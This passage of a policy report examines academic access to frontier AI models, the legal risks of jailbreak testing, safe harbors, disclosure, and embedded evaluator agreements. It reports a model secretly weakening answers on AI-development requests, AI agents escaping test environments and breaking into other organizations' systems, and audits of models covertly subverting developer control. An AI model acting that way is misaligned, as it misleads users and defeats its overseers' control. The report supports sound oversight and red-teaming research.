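| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three Plus seats for up to a year | Application rounds | None beyond a customer's account | Depth, resources, legal protection |
| OpenAI: vetted cyber and biology access | Fewer filters in one field | Case by case | Depth, in part | Choice of questions, eligibility |
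| Google, Meta and xAI | Customer accounts, and open weights for some models | None | Depth, for the open models only | Depth and legal protection for the closed models |

The last row lists only what Google, Meta and xAI offer to anyone, so it may understate what they offer universities. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar program is generous. On present evidence, the safety research credits are the best general offer to academics, and they provide rather limited partial access.

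### How access narrowed in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first publicly available Mythos-class model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. When Fable detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. For cybersecurity and biology, however, users saw a notice when a weaker model took over.

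Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported fears that the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model. Complaints also came from companies. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect told Wired that Anthropic seemed not to trust anybody else to do AI research (cited in The Next Web, 2026).

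Anthropic agreed within two days to make its safeguards visible. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and released sooner. It called its choice to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, but it kept the limits, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

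Whether a model's limits are hidden or visible matters to anyone measuring it. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, of which 50 concern training AI. If hidden limits weaken the model's answers to those 50, the researcher publishes a score that is too low and has no way to find the mistake. With visible limits, the researcher can report 450 valid answers and 50 refusals. But nobody outside the company learns how well the model would have done on those 50, and AI research is one of the abilities safety evaluators most want to track.

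Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That average understates the effect on academics in the field, because people who study how to train models send far more of the affected requests than most users do.

Security researchers had a broader complaint. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (July 2026), Chris Thompson of the security company RemoteThreat described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the vetted programs. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group explained that filters struggle because the same prompt can serve attack and defense. A defender may need to ask an AI to exploit a bug to confirm that it is real and worth fixing. Both work in industry and use models to test other software, but an academic in the same field would send the same prompts.

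Anthropic has since loosened some of the filters. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5, and the model could now look for vulnerabilities but still could not write exploits for them. The biology filters fired 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. In June, Understanding AI had found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

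With the same release, Anthropic barred new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking. It wanted to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and said the change would apply to all users with future models. But safety researchers also use such edits to give a model a false history, which is one way to see how it would behave in a situation that is hard to stage. They can still edit a conversation without the thinking, but this makes the experiment less realistic.

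### Open-weight models as a substitute

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model avoids nearly all of these problems. They can read its internal activity, retrain it, remove its tendency to refuse and run it as often as their hardware allows. The developer cannot suspend their account or replace the model halfway through a study. The security researchers in Begeek's report were moving to these models, including the Chinese model GLM, and some liked the privacy. Paolo Stagno of the security company CrowdFense preferred to look for vulnerabilities with local models because a cloud service might leak any he found.

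Open-weight models are now good enough to be worth studying for their own sake. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is larger. The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than many departments own.

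Researchers still lack the training data, but closed models are no better in this respect. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they disclose, and one indicator is whether any financially independent outsider has direct access to the training data. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI zero on that indicator. Across the 29 indicators from data acquisition to the allocation of computing power, OpenAI scored one point, for describing its web crawler.

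The larger difficulty is that a closed product contains more than a model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of Fable's classifiers as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research, the gap between the two versions of the 5.2 model was less than one percentage point. The safeguards can therefore change a score by several points or by less than one, and an outsider can't tell which from the open-weight model alone.

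Monitoring is another difference between open-weight and closed models. Someone attacking a downloaded model can try a million prompts unobserved, while a customer who tries a few hundred on a closed one may lose the account. A success rate measured on an open-weight model may therefore overstate the danger of a monitored product. It could also understate the danger, because a closed model may have a flaw from its training that no open model shares. A product connected to a user's email and files also gives an attacker more targets than a model running alone on a university computer.

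Researchers can use an open-weight model to develop a technique for exposing hidden abilities, and anyone with access to a closed model can then apply the technique there. Findings about a particular weakness are harder to generalize. To learn whether a weakness in Kimi also exists in Claude or ChatGPT, a researcher still has to attack Claude or ChatGPT from an account that Anthropic or OpenAI can close.

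## The legal risks of testing without permission, and the protections on offer

A researcher who tests a public model without asking will most likely face no consequences, and the next most likely outcome is a closed account. A lawsuit is much less likely, and prosecution less likely still. Most of the debate about protecting researchers has concerned the law, but the known harm to people who test generative models has come from account suspensions.

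### Losing the account

A developer's terms of service bind customers to its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with a model. If a customer breaks the policy, the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract. According to Longpre and colleagues, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney in March 2024 all prohibited much of what red teamers do, including jailbreaking.

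Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four of these companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't count the cases or judge what the researchers had done. They describe only one case, in which an artist's tests found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, explanation or refund. This soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney suspended researchers most often, while OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its policy.

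A suspended researcher also had little chance of finding out why. Of the seven companies whose policies Longpre and colleagues compared, only Google and Inflection gave users a justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process. Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had neither.

Suspension is a serious threat to a laboratory because its other projects often depend on the same account. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they waited to see what others could do without being punished, or chose milder tests, such as studying text instead of images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts. These reports come from informal conversations with people who already did safety research, so they leave out anyone the risk had deterred entirely. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers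 feared hurting their chances of being hired by the companies, a fear that no change to the terms of service would remove.

### Breach of contract

A developer could also sue a researcher for breaking its terms. In most contract cases, the company would have to show how much the breach cost it, and a few thousand prompts that the researcher paid for cost it very little. It would also be hard for the company to recover compensation for harm to its reputation from an accurate paper. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter a doctoral student who cannot afford a lawyer.

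Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Open weights don't entirely remove the legal risk. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

No developer is known to have sued an academic for testing a generative model. The nearest case that Longpre and colleagues cite is the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This is weak evidence that OpenAI would pursue a professor, because it was defending itself against a rich opponent. But it shows that a developer's lawyers may be willing to call prompting a form of hacking.

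### American computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. For someone testing a model, the main question is whether breaking the terms of service counts as exceeding authorization.

The Supreme Court came close to answering it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a license plate database in return for money, a purpose for which he was not allowed to use it, though he was allowed to use it for his work. The Court held that this did not violate the Act, because people exceed their authorization by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using the permitted parts for a bad reason.

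A customer who types a jailbreak into a chat box is in much the same position as the officer, because both have permission to use the system but use it for a purpose the owner forbids. A researcher who extracts another user's conversations is in a weaker position, because customers never had permission to see each other's conversations. The Court left open whether contract terms alone can put part of a computer off limits, so the legal defence for ordinary jailbreaking is good but not certain to succeed.

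Getting around a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A developer that has explicitly withdrawn a researcher's permission could make the same argument if the researcher opens a second account under another name. The developer would usually still have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, although it could count the cost of investigating.

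The Justice Department announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. It defined such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so the policy offers real reassurance to a professor who looks for ways to steal data through a chatbot, but less to one who studies whether the chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Companies can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. In late 2024 the department was considering protections for people who report flaws in AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*.

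According to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the ten bills on advanced AI regulate developers but include no safe harbor for security researchers who use AI in their work. A Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. Developers might respond with stricter filters, which would also block researchers' requests.

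Developers can't remove every legal risk. In some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even to test a safeguard. A developer's promise also doesn't bind third parties, which matters more now that researchers test agents. Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in July, Anthropic models escaped from test environments, reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. If a professor's test agent did the same, the victims could complain to the police whatever the developer had promised.

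### The ban on bypassing technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) makes it generally unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office put it in its 2024 rule. Software is a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as circumvention. Copyright owners can sue over violations. Criminal liability requires a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so it would apply to few academics.

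Every three years, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing digital locks. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) described a petition to let researchers bypass the locks on generative AI to study bias. The request later grew to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on security research law, supported it. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote in favor of protection.

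Opponents replied that the supporters had not identified any technical lock on a generative model that researchers needed the exemption to bypass. IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* also quotes their complaint that the supporting record was "sparse, undeveloped". The Copyright Office had similar doubts, and its staff began the April 2024 hearing by asking supporters which copyrighted works and locks they had in mind and why their methods counted as circumvention.

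In October 2024, the Office recommended against the exemption and the Librarian denied it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had supported one modeled on the existing exemption for security research. The Office's general counsel said the two disagreed because the telecommunications agency considers policy, while the Office has to ask what section 1201 allows it to do.

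The researchers lost the exemption but gained something from the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose authors had an interest because the Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification, lists three methods that the Office did not consider circumvention:

- using prompt injections or jailbreaks to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
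- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests

A researcher who receives a legal threat under section 1201 for any of these can cite the Office's view. That view is not a complete defense, because the second method could still lead to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone who breaks encryption to study bias may violate section 1201, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

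The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on medical device repair, so the exemption for security research should survive. The Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, but does not say in its summary whether any concerns AI research. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. The new exemptions would take effect in October 2027.

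A forecaster should give this round little weight. If Perlmutter's reasoning was right, even a generous exemption would not remove the main obstacle, which is that the developer could still close the researcher's account.

### Britain and the European Union

The British equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no defense for good-faith research. In May 2026, the government announced that it would overhaul the Act (Zukas, 2026, *Britain Is Finally Giving Security Researchers the Legal Cover*). But by the end of June, *Policy Pulse* was reporting that the planned defense would cover only 300 of the country's 69,600 security researchers. A defense that narrow would probably leave out most academics who test AI.

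A cross-party group of peers has proposed a review instead. Their amendment to another bill would give the government 12 months to report on whether good-faith researchers need a defense. The House of Lords had not debated it by early September.

In the European Union, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalize intentional access to a computer system without right, at least when the person gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Each country writes its own offense and exceptions, so researchers on a multi-country project may face different rules for the same test. Latvia consulted on a draft protection for researchers in August 2026, and *Policy Pulse* criticized it for making protection depend on the effects of the research, regardless of the researcher's intent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives outside evaluators some protection.

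### The safe harbor proposal

The two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues called for in their 2024 open letter need no new law, only promises from each developer.

Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would bring no claim under section 1201, treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that prohibit it. If someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise would cover research into any flaw, including a model's ability to produce anything the usage policy forbids.

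The technical safe harbor would require the developer to make only reasonable efforts to keep researchers' accounts open. The developer would also promise not to limit research on the grounds that the findings might hurt the company. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to run this. Trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys, or the developer could review suspensions afterward through a transparent appeals process.

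In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across another person's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argued that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is removing that clause, because it lets a company that dislikes a finding decide afterward that the researcher acted in bad faith.

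### Would a safe harbor shelter attackers?

Developers reasonably object that a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts may also keep attackers' accounts open, because filters can't distinguish researchers' prompts from attackers'.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, however they describe themselves. A person who kept a dangerous finding secret, or used it, would have broken the rules and could not claim the protection in court. The developer could still enforce its policies against anyone the protection didn't cover.

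This answers the objection to the legal safe harbor. Criminals don't rely on a company's promise not to sue them, so withdrawing the promise mainly deters honest people. The answer is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because a court can review a researcher's conduct a year later, but by then an attacker with an open account already has the instructions. Longpre and colleagues accept that an exemption from moderation may need review in advance, or at least when the developer suspends someone.

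Advance approval deals with most of the remaining risk. A university that vouches for its researchers would be responsible for any misuse of their keys, and the developer could trace that misuse to a person. But approval can become another form of favoritism if the developer works with only a few universities or leaves out its critics. It would be sensible to require approval for tests involving biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, and to rely on quick appeals for everything else. A study of flattery or racial bias gives an attacker almost nothing useful, so there is little reason to make researchers wait for a committee to approve it.

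### What the promises cover

OpenAI was the first to respond. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the limits of both phrases unclear. In June 2024, three of the group, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, asked for government backing in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. By February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection (*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*).

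In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programs, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that other organizations can adopt to protect researchers instead of drafting their own. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety research and other work on unintended behavior. HackerOne already had a safe harbor statement for traditional security research, and its *Safe Harbor* page now offers both.

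The two kinds of text can differ by a single phrase. IBM's (2025) policy uses the Justice Department's phrase, "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not protect a researcher who studies harmful advice.

| Text | Does it cover what a model says or does? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Meta, March 2024 | No, only traditional security flaws | The company alone judged good faith |
| OpenAI, after its 2024 change | Partly, through "academic model safety research" | Unclear limits |
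| IBM, February 2025 | Only if the behavior counts as a security flaw | Harm that occurs without an attacker |
| HackerOne's AI template, January 2026 | Yes | No effect until a developer adopts it |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Yes, including outputs the usage policy forbids | Depends on developers' consent |

Anthropic and OpenAI offer research credits, but these don't protect researchers who test without permission, because the usual usage policies still apply. A safe harbor for "security research" posted on a developer's website is weak evidence that the developer also protects research on model behavior.

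### Reporting a flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that accept more than software bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher tells only OpenAI, then Google and Anthropic may stay exposed, along with every business that has built a product on their models.

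Computer security already has a routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it and then publishes. The usual 90-day window is getting shorter as AI finds flaws faster. Anthropic cut its own window to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Google's bug-hunting team will move to 30 days in 2028.

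Anthropic's disclosure windows apply to flaws it finds in other people's software, so they don't oblige it to accept the same terms for Claude. Researchers can still cite them in a negotiation, because a developer that expects others to fix a critical flaw within 30 days would find it awkward to ask a professor to stay silent for a year.

But many faults in a model have no patch. A tendency to flatter users, for example, may persist until the developer trains a new model. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* therefore separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, be widely recognized as undesirable, give attackers real help in the near term, and have a feasible technical fix. These include a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work for almost any request. Transluce reports security vulnerabilities to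 the developer before making them public. It classes most of what it finds as behavioral flaws, and keeping these secret for long would often protect the developer more than the public.

### Before, during and after a test

The steps below are a judgment about how an academic can keep these risks low. Researchers should still get advice from their university's lawyers before any test that involves dangerous material or other people's systems.

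1. **Decide whether the test needs a closed model.** If the aim is to develop a method, an open-weight model avoids the account risk.
2. **Read the usage policy, terms of service and disclosure policy, and save dated copies.** Look for whether the safe harbor covers model behavior, who judges good faith, and whether it protects accounts. A developer can change these pages during a study.
3. **If the text doesn't clearly cover the test, ask for written permission.** Describe the methods, the expected number of requests and the end date. If the developer refuses, the university's lawyers should decide whether the study goes ahead. If it doesn't reply, a low-risk study may still be worth doing, as long as the group can afford to lose the account.
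4. **Drop or redesign any test that would produce illegal material, expose other people's data or require getting around a ban.** No developer's promise makes these safe.
5. **Keep the test apart from the laboratory's other work.** Use an account in the researcher's real name, with its own payment card if the terms allow, so that one suspension doesn't stop every project.
6. **Run agents in an environment with no internet access.** After the July escapes, Anthropic made this the default for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It is just as sensible for a university.
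7. **Record every request, response, refusal and error, with the time and the model version.** These logs let others check the result, and they are also the best evidence of good faith. Stop once there is enough evidence to establish the fault.
8. **If the developer suspends the account, appeal and don't open another.** Send the saved policies and the study plan with the appeal, and note the dates, because the suspension is itself a finding about access.
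9. **Sort the findings before reporting them.** Report a security vulnerability privately, with a publication date of 30 to 90 days later. For a behavioral flaw, a short period for the developer to correct factual errors is usually enough.
10. **Send a report that the developer can reproduce.** Companies now receive floods of AI-generated reports. In September, *Policy Pulse* noted that only one in five vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos had identified in the program curl held up when its maintainer checked them. A vague report from a stranger may go unread.
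11. **Tell other developers if the attack works on their models too**, and give them the same publication date.
12. **Publish the conditions along with the results.** The paper should state what permission the researchers had, which terms applied, whether the developer suspended anyone or asked for changes, and what the authors left out for safety.

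## How to read a conditional access agreement

A professor who tests a public model without permission may lose their account but can publish everything they find. An embedded evaluator gets access to some of the developer's internal systems, and in return the developer gets a say in who does the evaluation, what they examine and what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both started programs of this kind in autumn 2026. Their terms matter to universities, though none has signed them, because a developer that later offers professors deep access will probably start from the same clauses.

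### From the Hugging Face attack to the pilots

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then gave information about the incident to METR and to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In a September 9 letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of this audit and allowed data on only one week of the operation. The letter also cited research suggesting that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The senator relied on a newspaper report and wrote only that OpenAI "may have limited" the audit. If the report was right, the auditors could have described that week accurately and still left the public with the wrong idea of the whole operation.

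In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on each leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei proposes that these evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on September 12.

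The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of the same month set conditions for such access, including protection from retaliation and limits on what a developer could redact and for how long.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. It wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Constantin reported that OpenAI asked them to check whether the evidence was sound and whether its teams had followed the conditions in a safety case. Developers would get time to fix the problems assessors found before publication and could request redactions.

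By October 12, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treated the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and was writing an opinion piece, so the article is weak evidence about why OpenAI let the three go. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could affect the evaluations, because employees who have just seen colleagues fired may be slower to tell an outsider about a problem.

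Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced its four pilots on November 16. By then, both companies had also promised outside evaluation in a White House accord.

| Agreement | What the evaluator studies | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Internal tools and systems, company equipment and a workspace, for six people |
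| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff, for six people over four months |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of the model's work during training and tests, and monitoring records |
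| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts, for six weeks |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The models' internal activity, using Goodfire's own software |

### Scope and duration

The scope clause sets what the evaluator may examine, and it can make a report misleading even if nobody edits the text. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. An evaluator who can see every training run would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it existed, so a clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. If the evaluator sees only half the runs, and the fault is equally likely to show up in either half, the chance of finding it falls to 40% and a clean report lowers the estimate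 only to 13%. If the developer steers the evaluator away from the worst runs, and the chance of finding the fault falls to 10%, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 18%. All three reports could have the same wording.

Under OpenAI's agreement with METR, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches, but only within one specified training run. This is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model gets rewards for success), a sensible place to start because new misbehavior could well appear there. But a reassuring result would apply only to that run, not to the company's other models.

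Apollo Research has a wider scope but works from claims that OpenAI has set out. These are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, that demanding tests don't bring out such subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. All four claims are reassuring. A single clear counterexample would refute any of the first three, while supporting them takes a long search in the right places. Apollo will begin with "selected" models and checkpoints, so a reader of its reports should check who selected them and how.

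Transluce's agreement has the best safeguard against a narrow scope. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. For example, if Transluce asked for the records of a run in which alarms had gone off and OpenAI refused, the refusal would appear in the report, and readers would know that the conclusions didn't cover those records.

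This works only for things the evaluator knows to ask for. If nobody tells the evaluator that a log exists, the evaluator won't request it, the company won't have to refuse, and the report won't mention it. A narrow scope therefore does more damage when the evaluator also has little contact with employees.

Duration has a similar effect. Transluce's six weeks start in early December and include about 30 weekdays, minus Christmas and New Year. That exceeds the 20-business-day minimum but leaves little slack if an early request takes two weeks to answer. Apollo's four months leave time for false starts. Anthropic pledged "ongoing" access, which would let METR return to a question when a new model changes the answer.

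A short pilot also gives the developer a choice about renewal. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this one with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its first report around the time it negotiates the terms of the next assessment. Readers could not tell if Transluce softened a finding to get better terms, though nothing suggests it would. The same problem would arise with a professor whose access has to be renewed.

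### Staff approval, payment and conflicts of interest

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are all fair grounds for rejection. But it could also cite confidentiality to reject a researcher who has publicly criticized the company. Transluce has promised to report declined requests for access, and reporting declined team members would also be useful. Without that, an evaluator that expects a rejection may propose someone less critical instead, and then even the evaluator's own records would show no refusal.

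Payment is easier to check. Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. An evaluator can hardly avoid this support when the models run only on the developer's computers. It still gives the developer some control, because an evaluator who runs out of computing time has to ask for more. A good report would state how much computing time the evaluator requested and how much it received.

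Goodfire, which makes software for studying the inner workings of models, is the hardest of the four to treat as an independent check. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and they will use the results to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish some findings during the work. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, the work may improve safety inside OpenAI more than it helps the public judge that safety, so a forecaster should count it as help with engineering.

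METR's independence has drawn more criticism, although it takes no money from AI companies. Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

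The comparison with accountants is fair, but it sets a stricter standard than the field can meet at present, because most of the people who can assess these models trained and worked with the people who build them. The point about authority is harder to answer, since a bank supervisor has legal powers and stays whether or not the bank likes the last report, while METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay. METR's *Updates* give some reason to expect staffing to improve, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. They also list six pieces of work on Anthropic's models or risk reports between March and early November. Because the two work together so often, each has a lot to lose from a quarrel, even though neither pays the other a fee.

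Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, and the protocols OpenAI published with its pilots include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. It is worth checking whether these clauses cover past jobs and job offers, which the AEF-1 checklist can miss. If the report lists its evaluators by name, a reader can look up where they have worked.

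### What employees may tell an evaluator

Employees know things their team didn't write down, such as that someone dropped a test because the results looked bad. OpenAI's terms for Apollo put two controls on what evaluators can learn from employees.

OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with evaluators, a practice called whitelisting. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when the evaluators have already identified an expert, but it does little for a junior engineer who has noticed something wrong and doesn't want management to know who raised it. Such a person will probably stay quiet, and nothing in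 the report will show that they did.

The other control, attestation, applies afterward. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for three days. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI agrees, the finding goes into the report as confirmed by the company, which makes it stronger than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo can also look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report it without relying on the engineer or the attestation.

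There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual guess. But evaluators who request attestation reveal to OpenAI what they have heard. If only three people on the approved list worked on monitoring, managers could easily guess who talked. After the October dismissals, employees might want written protection from retaliation before they take that risk. Evaluators could reduce the risk by searching the records first and requesting attestation only when the search fails.

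### Redaction

Developers and evaluators both accept that some redaction is necessary. Access agreements differ in what the developer may remove and what the evaluator may reveal about the redactions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and its readers' ability to assess them. The ban on redacting findings solely because they are unfavorable is valuable, but it will rarely settle a dispute, because unfavorable evidence from inside a company is nearly always confidential too, and OpenAI could usually give that as its reason.

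Transluce has editorial control over its report, but its terms let OpenAI request the redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The last phrase covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees, because public information is available without embedding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic as keeping the authority to *require* certain redactions. An evaluator who may refuse a redaction is in a much better position than one who must comply, so when an agreement says "request", a reader should check whether the evaluator can refuse.

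*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, and that METR's use of internal tools is nearly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment team. METR's published work shows how much a developer can still remove without a veto.

In its early 2026 report on four developers, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. A reader could largely accept that report as written. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, which leaves a reader much less to check. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without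 revealing what they hid.

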